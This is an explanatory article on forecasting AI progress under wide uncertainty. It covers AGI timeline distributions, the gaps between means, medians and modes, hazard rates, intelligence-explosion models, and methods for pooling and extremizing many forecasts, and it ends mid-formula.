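# Forecasting AI progress when uncertainty is wide: central estimates, distributions, aggregation and scoring

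## What a forecast of AI progress has to state

AI forecasting means predicting when AI will reach a stated level of ability, or how fast it will change something measurable such as economic output. A forecast of a date is called an AI timeline. The date is usually for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people are paid for, though definitions vary widely. Researchers, companies, economists and forecasting websites publish such forecasts, and most reach the public as a single year or growth rate.

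The claim that AGI probably won't arrive for ten or twenty years is compatible with the claim that it might arrive within three. Someone who puts the chance of arrival within three years at 16%, and the chance of waiting more than ten at 60%, believes both. This raises three questions: how to turn evidence into a full probability distribution over dates or rates, whether a forecast centred on slow progress can coherently include a substantial chance of fast progress, and what happens to that chance when somebody combines several people's forecasts or scores them against events.

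Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, describe the methods now in use. Some forecasters survey AI researchers. Others run crowd platforms and prediction markets, model the computing power available for training AI, or extend measured trends. The central estimates lie far apart: 2047 in a 2023 survey of researchers, about 2033 in early 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The review rates the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any particular year as a weak one, since AGI has not arrived and so nobody has a track record of dating it. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, which its human authors then checked and revised.)

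### Reading a distribution

The forecaster with the 16% might divide their full 100% probability across future years as follows. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and we assume for now that AGI is certain to arrive within a century.

| Years from now | Probability in the period | Probability per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 to 4 | 12% | 6% | 22% |
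| 4 to 10 | 18% | 3% | 40% |
| 10 to 20 | 20% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 to 50 | 30% | 1% | 90% |
| 50 to 100 | 10% | 0.2% | 100% |

Probability per year is the probability density, the height of the curve on a graph. The running total is the cumulative distribution, which gives the chance that AGI has arrived by each date. The 10th percentile is the date at which the running total reaches 10%, here two years from now, and the 90th is the date at which it reaches 90%, here fifty years from now. The range between them is the 80% interval, with a 10% chance on each side.

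The three possible central estimates differ widely. The median, with half the probability on either side, is 15 years. The mean, which weights each waiting time by its probability, is about 23 years. The mode, where the density peaks, lies between two and four years, but a reader who took it for the expected date would be wrong, because the chance of arrival within four years is only 22%. The mean depends heavily on the last row of the table, where probability is spread thinly. Extending that row to 200 years raises the mean to almost 28 years but doesn't change the median or the mode. Forecasters therefore need to state which central estimate they are giving, and even then it leaves out most of the information in the table.

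### Dates and rates

Economists usually forecast a rate, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), rather than a date. Faster progress means a higher rate but an earlier date. An event still to come cannot arrive before today, so a distribution over dates is cut off on the fast side and has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean towards slow progress. A distribution over growth rates typically clusters near ordinary growth and has a long tail of very high values, which pulls the mean towards fast progress. The phrase "fast tail" covers both the early end of a distribution over dates and the high end of a distribution over growth rates, so an economist's 90th percentile and a timeline forecaster's 10th describe the same sort of world.

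When the rate of progress is uncertain, dividing the distance to a milestone by the mean rate gives a date earlier than the mean date. Suppose a milestone is 8 units of progress away, and progress is equally likely to run at 1, 2 or 4 units a year. The wait is then 8, 4 or 2 years. The median rate of 2 units a year gives the correct median wait of 4 years. The mean rate of 2⅓ units a year gives a wait of about 3.4 years, but the mean wait is about 4.7 years.

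In this literature, "pessimistic" and "optimistic" can also refer to either the speed of AI progress or its effects. Sarma and colleagues warn that pessimistic forecasts, meaning forecasts of slow progress, may reduce investment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes experts as more optimistic about AI than the public, meaning that they expect it to do more good. From here on, a pessimistic forecast is a forecast of slow progress, whether the forecaster thinks fast progress would be good or bad.

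### What counts as arrival, and what if it never comes

The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with an entry that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the entry comes with no definition. The report grades its own predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten from 2025. But without a definition, nobody can say in advance what would make "AGI 2027" a miss.

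*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes the complaint much further. It argues that generality is relative to a set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks and a resource budget, so a date for AGI that omits these has no formal meaning. This seems right about bare dates, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by stating them. Sarma and colleagues make a similar reply to the worry that AI abilities are jagged, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others. If AGI means expert performance on every task, the target is coherent however unevenly AI improves. But uneven improvement makes intermediate progress harder to interpret, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very near the goal or very far from it.

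Small changes of wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The RAND review explains the first term inconsistently, in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task and in another as systems that do most professions as well as a typical person. Even a precise definition may miss what people care about. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes robotics and too loose because it ignores the ability to pursue long tasks, so an AI could meet it and still fail at most remote jobs.

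Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three events that people confuse: a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Public statements often supply some of these parts and omit others. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind gives a window of two to three years and a definition, the full range of human cognitive abilities, but no probability. His co-founder Shane Legg does give one: Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that he had raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. (Does "by 2028" include 2028? For a forecast this close, the answer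 matters.)

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, come closer to stating a forecast in full. Their milestone is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI ones than employ the best humans with no AI. They think this will likely happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition matters because they urge an industry-wide pause in the same post, and a reader who thinks a pause is likely should expect a later date.

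The most common unstated condition is that AGI will arrive at some future date. A distribution also needs to assign probability to "never" and "already". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can achieve it. The sample is small, but an average of years cannot include either answer.

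The Forecasting Research Institute handled the problem by asking its panel two questions. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The second question was when this would happen, if it did, and the answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

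These experts' unconditional median for AGI is around 2057, not 2050. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This calculation is rough, since the product of two panel medians need not equal the panel's median for the product, but any chance that AGI never arrives makes the median later. For the invented forecaster above, a 20% chance of "never" moves the median from 15 years to 22.5, but reduces the chance of arrival within three years only from 16% to about 13%. The forecaster then has no finite mean, because "never" has no finite arrival time to include in the average.

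### Where the spread comes from

A wide distribution can reflect chance in the process, ignorance of the numbers that govern it, or doubt about whether one has the right model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference clearly, using a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies the AI's capability and shortens the average wait for the next. The "explosion" is the moment when capability becomes infinite and the model stops making sense. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

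Even if every parameter were known exactly, chance alone would leave the timing of the explosion uncertain. If each improvement doubles capability and the first takes four and a half months on average, the explosion comes after 19 months on average. But there is a one in twenty chance that it comes within about 10 months, and a one in twenty chance that it takes more than about 32. As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining.

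Even without chance in the process, a forecast can be wide because a parameter is uncertain. The loop explodes only if a quantity *r*, which compares the returns to extra research effort with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find, exceeds 1. Li and colleagues fit a distribution to a published 90% interval for *r*, from about 0.73 to 2.09, and get a 74% chance of an explosion. If one happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The mean wait is infinite even when an explosion is certain, because values of *r* barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. Including the 26% chance of no explosion, the probability of still waiting after ten years is 31%. Better measurement of *r* could reduce this kind of uncertainty.

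Uncertainty about the model is harder to quantify. In a separate version of the equations, Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the feedback loop. With any delay, however short, capability never becomes infinite, so the equations no longer give an explosion date. Capability still grows faster than exponentially, so a practical milestone might arrive at about the same time. Estimating *r* more carefully in the original equations would not have revealed that a delay removes the explosion date.

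In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues inferred, from estimates by the AI evaluation organisation METR, that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Less than three months earlier they had published distributions from their own model, and the most aggressive of these gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Something unlikely may have happened, the parameters may have been wrong, or the model may have lacked a mechanism. Lifland and colleagues examine the last two possibilities and reach no strong conclusion. The measurement may also be off, since METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3 times. A distribution taken straight from a model accounts at best for chance and uncertainty about the parameters, so the forecaster has to widen it by judgement. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*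 reports that one of the research group Epoch's models, run on default inputs, gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, with the warning that this was not the all-things-considered view of Epoch's staff.

### One person's uncertainty and many people's disagreement

All of this spread can belong to one person's forecast. Disagreement between forecasters is a separate quantity, and you can't infer the size of either from the other. If one forecaster is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2060, they disagree by thirty years even though neither is uncertain. Two forecasters who share a median of 2045 and an 80% interval from 2028 to 2100 agree, but both are very uncertain.

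Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. (The question may already be out of date. Li and colleagues note that by October 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had described one of the problems as apparently settled, after OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument.) Agreeing on a definition resolves some disputes of this kind, but not all. The review observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A survey that publishes only its respondents' medians records that disagreement but doesn't show how much probability any one of them gives to the next three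 years.

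## Whether a slow central estimate allows a real chance of fast progress

A forecaster's median only loosely limits the probability they can give to the next three years. If their median date for AGI is 2050, they give a 50% chance of arrival before then, so their chance of arrival before 2030 can be anything from zero to 50%. A forecaster might think that current methods will either succeed almost at once or fail and leave the field without a working approach for a generation. They could then put 49% on the next three years, nothing on the two decades after that, and 51% on 2050 and later. These beliefs are odd but consistent with each other.

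Lower percentiles limit the chance of early arrival more tightly than the median does. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%, allowing for the possibility of no AGI this century. Anyone who agrees can put the chance of AGI by 2030 at no more than about 20%. The mode sets no such limit. Suppose a forecast assigns a 4.9% probability to arrival in each of the next nineteen years and 5% to arrival in the twentieth. The twentieth year is the most likely, but the chance that AGI arrives before then is 93%.

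A forecast with a slow median can include up to a 50% chance of fast progress. If the slow central estimate is a mean, the maximum chance depends on whether the forecast is for a growth rate or a date.

### What a slow mean rules out

Suppose an economist's distribution for growth has a mean of 3% a year, and the economist is sure that growth won't fall below 2%. They can then give growth of 15% or more a probability of at most 1/13, or about 8%. The excess of growth over 2% is never negative, and its mean is 1 percentage point. If growth of 15% or more has probability *p*, it contributes at least 13*p* points to that mean, because the excess is then at least 13 points. The other outcomes can't contribute less than zero, so 13*p* is at most 1.

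Markov's inequality gives the general result that a quantity that can't be negative and has mean *m* has at most an *m*/*a* chance of reaching a level *a*. The economist could reach the limit only by putting a probability of 12/13 on growth of exactly 2% and 1/13 on exactly 15%. A more natural forecast would give 15% growth a much lower probability. For example, if the ordinary outcomes average 2.5%, a mean of 3% allows only a 4% chance of 15% growth.

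The limit depends heavily on the floor. If growth can't fall below zero, the same mean allows up to a 20% chance of growth at 15% or more. A floor of −5% allows up to 40%, and with no floor there is no limit, because a small chance of a severe enough collapse can offset any amount of explosive growth. But average growth far below zero over decades would mean lasting economic ruin, so an economist who doesn't expect ruin can't combine a mean of 3% with a large chance of explosive growth.

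A slow mean date is far less restrictive. Someone who gives a 90% chance to AGI in one year and a 10% chance to AGI in 241 years has a mean wait of 25 years. Even if they are certain that AGI will arrive within a century, a mean wait of 25 years allows a chance of up to 78% that it arrives within four. (Apply Markov's inequality to the number of years by which arrival beats the hundred-year deadline, which has a mean of 75.)

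The difference arises because a mean is sensitive to extreme values, and for dates the extreme values are all late. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. As Müller and Bostrom point out, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but could not give an extremely early answer. With 170 respondents, changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 17 years. These figures describe the spread of opinion across people, but the same arithmetic applies to the spread of one person's beliefs.

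### A waiting time with three different centres

The lognormal distribution is a common choice for waiting times, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses it for his own AGI timeline. A wait is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The uncertainty is then symmetric in ratios, so a wait of at least twice the median is exactly as likely as a wait of at most half the median. Lognormal distributions tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together.

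If a lognormal forecast has a median of 12 years and a log-standard deviation of 1.2, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 3.3. About two thirds of the probability then lies between 3.6 and 40 years.

| Summary | Calculation | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 12 × exp(−1.28 × 1.2) | 2.6 |
| Mode | 12 × exp(−1.2²) | 2.8 |
| Median | 12 | 12 |
| Mean | 12 × exp(1.2² ÷ 2) | 25 |
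| 90th percentile | 12 × exp(1.28 × 1.2) | 56 |

The chance of arrival within four years follows from the logarithm of 4/12, which is −1.10. Dividing that by the standard deviation of 1.2 gives −0.92, and a normal variable lies at least 0.92 standard deviations below its mean 18% of the time. This forecaster therefore gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving within four years, even though the mean arrival time is 25 years away. The mean isn't a typical outcome here, since the same forecast gives a 73% chance that AGI arrives sooner.

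The mode is so early because equal lengths on the logarithmic scale cover fewer calendar years at the early end. The stretch from 2 to 4 years is as long on that scale as the stretch from 12 to 24, but its probability is spread over two calendar years instead of twelve. So although the curve peaks at 12 years on the logarithmic scale, the probability per year peaks at 2.8 years.

### How the chance changes from year to year

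A forecaster also needs to know what to believe if some years pass and AGI hasn't arrived. Write *F*(*t*) for the chance of arrival within *t* years. Seen from today, the chance of arrival during the year after *t* is *F*(*t* + 1) − *F*(*t*). Someone who reaches *t* without AGI can rule out the earlier dates, so they divide this by 1 − *F*(*t*), the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then. The result is the yearly hazard, the chance of arrival in the coming year given that AGI hasn't arrived yet. For very short intervals, the hazard becomes a rate, the probability density at *t* divided by 1 − *F*(*t*).

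For the lognormal forecast above, the yearly hazard rises for about five years and then declines.

| Year | Chance, seen from today | Chance, if AGI has not arrived before that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 3rd | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 5th | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| 11th | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 21st | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 51st | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The hazard starts low because the distribution gives almost no probability to very short waits. It later declines because every year without AGI is evidence that the problem is one of the hard ones. Sweet (1990), in *On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution*, showed that every lognormal distribution has this pattern: the hazard starts at zero, rises to a single maximum and falls very slowly back towards zero. (He was correcting published graphs that had drawn it wrongly.)

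Because the hazard declines slowly, a forecaster who starts with this distribution and keeps to it has to move the median date back as years pass without AGI. After four years, the median is still almost 12 years away, and after twelve years, it is 15 years away. People often complain that AGI is always the same distance in the future. The complaint is sometimes fair, but a forecaster can move the date back like this without being evasive.

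### Fast growth as a minority scenario

A forecast of output has to account for uncertainty about the growth rate. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the economy grows at 2.5% a year for the next 20 years and a 15% chance that it grows at 15% a year, with continuous compounding in both cases. The 15% probability is invented, but economists in a recent survey assigned a similar probability, 14%, to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The same kind of mixture also affects what bond prices imply about growth.

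In the ordinary scenario, output after 20 years is exp(0.5), or 1.65 times today's. In the fast scenario, it is exp(3), or about 20 times today's. The ordinary scenario has an 85% probability, so median growth is 2.5% a year and median output is 1.65 times today's. Mean growth is 0.85 × 2.5% + 0.15 × 15%, or 4.4% a year. Mean output is 0.85 × 1.65 + 0.15 × 20.1, or about 4.4 times today's, which would take steady growth of about 7.4% a year.

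So the same beliefs imply three different growth rates: 2.5%, 4.4% and 7.4%. An economist could reasonably call any of them "expected growth", but they have different uses. The middle outcome is 2.5%. The right rate for estimating average tax revenue is 7.4%, if revenue is a fixed share of output. The right rate for judging how well off people will be on average is 4.4%, if each doubling of output is worth the same however rich the economy already is.

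The fast scenario accounts for 68% of mean output but has no effect on the median. Raising its probability from 15% to 45% would increase mean output to almost ten times today's but leave the median at 1.65, so a reader who saw only the median couldn't tell the two forecasts apart.

The gap between the 4.4% and the 7.4% is an instance of Jensen's inequality. On a graph of output after 20 years against the growth rate, the curve bends upwards, because each extra percentage point of growth adds more output than the one before. A straight line from the slow scenario to the fast one therefore lies above the curve. A 15% chance of the fast scenario puts the average outcome 15% of the way along that line, at a growth rate of 4.4% and an output of 4.4, but the curve's height at that growth rate is only 2.4. In general, if a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as large as its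 value at the average, and the two are equal only if there is no uncertainty or the relevant stretch of the curve is straight.

The gap also widens with time. The steady growth rate that matches mean output is 4.5% over one year, 7.4% over twenty and 11.2% over fifty, and it approaches 15% as the horizon lengthens. The beliefs about growth stay the same, but compounding gives the fast scenario a growing share of mean output.

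Medians avoid this problem because, if more growth always means more output, the median growth rate produces the median output. The inequality also explains the earlier result that the mean wait for a milestone is longer than the wait at the mean rate, since the curve of waiting time against rate bends upwards too. For the lognormal forecast, the mean is the median of 12 years multiplied by exp(0.72), or about two, which gives 25 years.

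### An explosion with an infinite mean wait

In the model by Li and colleagues described earlier, the wait for an intelligence explosion, if one happens, has a median of 17.3 months and an infinite mean. The model starts from an equation in the supplementary materials of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, for the period after AI systems have taken over all the work of AI research. If *A* is the quality of AI software, then

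d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + ε), where ε = λ − β.

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The feedback loop explodes if *r*, which is λ divided by β, is above 1. In that case ε is positive, growth speeds up as *A* increases, and *A* reaches infinity after a time of 1/(ε*g*), where *g* is the initial growth rate.

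Chan and colleagues use central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make ε 0.39, and assume that software progress initially doubles efficiency every four and a half months. The formula then gives an explosion after 16.6 months. Their calculation stops after nine doublings, at about 17 months, when progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and they don't take the infinity literally. If ε were a tenth as large, the explosion would take nearly 14 years.

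Li and colleagues add random improvements to this equation and then treat ε as uncertain. A wait longer than *t* requires ε to lie between zero and roughly 1/(*gt*), which for large *t* is a narrow interval next to the critical value. If the forecaster's density for ε is positive there, the probability in that interval is roughly proportional to its width. The chance of waiting longer than *t* therefore falls only as 1/*t*, so doubling *t* halves it.

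The mean wait is infinite if the tail falls off as 1/*t*. The mean is the sum, over all future moments, of the chance of still waiting. In the illustration by Li and colleagues, that chance is eventually about 8.67 months divided by *t*, so each doubling of the horizon adds about six months to the mean. The period from 10 to 20 years adds about six months, the period from 20 to 40 adds another six, and so on without end. Random arrival times alone wouldn't make the mean infinite, since their tail falls off exponentially.

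Including the 26% chance that no explosion happens raises the median from 17.3 months to about 27. A forecaster who reported only the mean would give an infinite expected wait, despite putting even odds on an explosion within about 27 months.

The size of the individual improvements matters too. The next table gives results from Li and colleagues for cases in which ε is known to be 0.39 and average growth (on the logarithmic scale) starts at the same rate.

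| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Mean wait (months) | 5th to 95th percentile (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost 0 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps, the mean wait gets longer but the chance of an explosion within a year goes up. Learning that progress depends on rare breakthroughs could therefore be a reason both to move the mean later and to raise the probability of very fast progress. But nobody knows how to measure the size of an "improvement" in real AI research, and Li and colleagues note that the comparison depends on which initial growth rate is held fixed.

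These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they are counted from the point when AI systems do all AI research, which a forecaster may think is decades off. The distribution for *r* is an illustrative curve fitted to one of three intervals that Chan and colleagues report for different subfields of AI research. The other two intervals run from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Fitting the same kind of curve to them gives chances of about 51% and 97%, respectively, that *r* is above 1, compared with 74% for the interval that Li and colleagues use.

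The intervals may also be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues explain that the estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make *r* too low. It may be hard to improve these estimates soon. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), researchers have no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research and no clear idea of what data they would need to measure the feedback loop.

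Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that raising *A* to a power is just one convenient way to write the feedback. If the rate of improvement were *A* multiplied by its own logarithm, growth would still outrun every exponential, but *A* would stay finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity. The equation might describe a large range of capabilities well and then fail when progress meets some limit. The date of a mathematical explosion is therefore a poor milestone for forecasters. The date at which capability reaches a stated finite level is a better one, and its mean could be finite where the mean explosion date is not.

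### Can a wide distribution justify anything?

Forecasts like the examples so far may seem to rule nothing out. If AGI arrives in 2029, the forecaster can point to the fast tail, and if it hasn't arrived by 2050, the forecaster can point to the slow median.

It has, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. A forecaster can raise the chance of arrival within four years only by taking probability away from later dates or from "never". There are also several ways in which a slow centre and a fast tail can fail to fit together:

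- The chance of an early date exceeds the chance of a later one. Someone with a 25% chance of AGI by 2035 can't have a 30% chance of AGI by 2030.
- The tail is too heavy for the mean. A 15% chance of growth at 15%, with growth never below 2%, implies a mean of at least 3.95%. A forecaster who also reports a mean of 3% has made a mistake.
- A consequence is more likely than something it requires. If growth of 15% by 2035 would require AGI, and AGI by 2035 has a 10% chance, such growth can't have a 20% chance.
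- The fast tail keeps moving forward while the median stays remote. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance in the next four years and expects to say the same every four years for as long as it hasn't arrived. Their median is then about 12 years away. They can't also put it at 50.
- The forecaster expects to change their mind in a known direction. Someone who gives 15% to AGI by 2030, but is certain that they will give it 5% next year, should give it 5% now.
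- The tail disappears when it matters. Someone who believes the 85/15 growth mixture, and then plans as if output were certain to be 1.65 times today's, isn't acting on their own forecast.

A critic can accept all this and still object that coherence is easy to achieve. A median of 12 years is compatible with either a 1% or a 30% chance of AGI within four years. The 18% in the lognormal example may simply result from choosing a lognormal with a large standard deviation.

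This is a good objection, and the way to test it is to hold the median at 12 years and change the rest.

| Distribution with a median of 12 years | Mean (years) | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, log-standard deviation 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.4% |
| Three-year minimum, then lognormal with log-standard deviation 1.2 | 21.5 | 3.4% |
| Lognormal, log-standard deviation 1.2 | 24.7 | 18% |
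| Same hazard every year | 17.3 | 21% |
| Lognormal, log-standard deviation 2 | 88.7 | 29% |

The shape of the distribution affects the chance of early arrival, but the lognormal doesn't make that chance unusually high. A constant hazard, with no peak and no unusual tail, makes it slightly higher. A wide distribution also doesn't guarantee a high chance of early arrival. If AGI needs a data centre that will take three years to build, adding that minimum wait cuts the chance of arrival within four years from 18% to about 3%, even though the 80% interval still runs from about 5 to 45 years.

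The critic who prefers 1.4% also has to explain why the chance of AGI rises so sharply after the first four years. In the first row of the table, the chance is 1.4% over those four years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance is 20% over the next four years, and if it still hasn't arrived, 37% over the four after that. The critic would have to say what is missing today that makes AGI nearly impossible before 2031, and why researchers are likely to have it within the decade after that.

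## How many forecasts are combined into one

Suppose a reader can't decide between the forecaster who gives AGI an 18% chance within four years and the critic who gives it 1.4%, and so takes an average. Averaging the probabilities gives 9.7%, but averaging the log odds gives 5.3%. Survey teams and forecasting platforms face the same choice of method when they combine hundreds of forecasts, and it matters most in the tails.

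### Five forecasts of one event

Say that five forecasters put the chance of economic growth above 10% in some future year at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 2%. The linear pool is the average of the probabilities,

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights it gives 10.7%, and the forecaster who said 40% contributes 8 of those 10.7 points.

The geometric mean of odds replaces each probability with its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies instead of adding:

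*P*/(1 − *P*) = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)]^*w*₁ × … × [*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)]^*w*ₙ.

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying the odds of all five forecasters and taking the fifth root gives odds of roughly 1 to 26.5, or a probability of 3.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

The methods differ greatly in how the combined forecast changes when one forecaster becomes more extreme. The table includes a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Taylor and Meng describe trimming as a way to control how spread out the combined forecast is.

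| Method | Original forecasts | Lowest falls from 0.5% to 0.005% | Highest rises from 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Linear pool | 10.7% | 10.6% | 18.7% |

If one of five forecasters cuts a small probability by a factor of 100, the linear pool hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. If that forecaster says exactly 0%, the geometric mean falls to zero whatever the other four think. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, couldn't use the geometric mean on the 2023 survey of AI researchers because in nearly every year many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

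Some forecasters then extremize the result, which means pushing it further from 50%, by raising the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1. A power of 1.5 turns the 3.6% into 0.7%, and a power of 2 turns it into 0.14%, which is lower than any of the five forecasts. In some cases, the pooled forecast should be more extreme than every forecast in it.

### Pooling whole distributions

A full distribution gives a probability for every threshold, so distributions can be averaged in two directions, which Adamczewski calls vertical and horizontal. Vertical methods, such as the linear pool, average the probabilities at each date or growth rate. Horizontal methods, such as quantile averaging, average the dates or growth rates at each probability.

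Take two economists. The slow economist's forecast for growth is a normal distribution around 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the fast economist's is the same shape around 10%. The linear pool is a mixture with two humps, and its mean is 6%. Its variance follows from an identity that *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research on pooling, gives for any linear pool:

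variance of the pool = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means.

The pool's variance here is 17, with 1 from within-forecaster uncertainty and 16 from disagreement between forecasters. The pool gives growth above 9% a probability of 42%, half the fast economist's 84%.

Quantile averaging averages the two 10th percentiles, then does the same for every other percentile. In symbols, *Q*(*u*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*u*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*u*), where *Q*(*u*) is the value at percentile *u*. Every percentile of the fast economist's forecast is 8 points above the slow economist's, so the result is a normal distribution around 6% with a standard deviation of 1. It gives a probability of about 0.1% to values above 9% and 95% to values between 4% and 8%, a range to which each economist gave about 2%.

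Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, proved that the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that averaging quantiles also preserves the shape of the forecasts if they all have the same one. Two bell curves therefore combine into a single bell curve, which doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed.

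Averaging dates also lets a few very late answers dominate the result, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. When the 2023 survey asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. Adamczewski therefore prefers the median, though with very low confidence. With an odd number of forecasters, the median also gives the same curve whether it is taken vertically, across probabilities, or horizontally, across quantiles. With an even number, the median is usually the average of the middle two values, so the two methods can give different curves. The median of our two economists' probabilities for growth above 9% is 42%, but taking the median of their quantiles gives a probability of 0.1%.

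### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and two forecasters each receive a clue about it. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each forecaster will then say 80% or 20%, and each will be calibrated, since events they put at 80% happen 80% of the time.

When both forecasters say 80%, every method of averaging gives 80%. But two independent clues that agree are 16 times as likely to be right (0.8 × 0.8) as wrong (0.2 × 0.2), so the event happens 94% of the time. When the forecasters disagree, the pool gives 50%, which is correct, so the pool is underconfident overall.

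Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events has this fault in general, and extended the result to other quantities in 2013. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) measures its size. A pool's probabilities imply an average squared error. If the forecasters are calibrated, the linear pool's actual average squared error is smaller than that by twice the expected disagreement, which is the average squared distance between the forecasters and the pool. In the example with two clues, the implied error is 0.189 and the disagreement is 0.029, so the actual error is 0.189 − 2 × 0.029 = 0.131.

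The same paper shows that quantile averaging is also underconfident when the forecasters are calibrated, as measured by a standard score for whole distributions.

Extremizing gives the correct answer in the example. Each forecaster's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and squaring the pooled odds gives 16 to 1. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, their agreement would add no information, and the correct answer would be 80%, without extremizing. The right power therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. In this simple setting, it ranges from 1 if they share everything to the number of forecasters if they share nothing.

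Another correction applies a curve to the linear pool after averaging. Gneiting and Ranjan, in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), define the beta-transformed linear pool as

*G*(*y*) = *B*(*w*₁*F*₁(*y*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*y*)),

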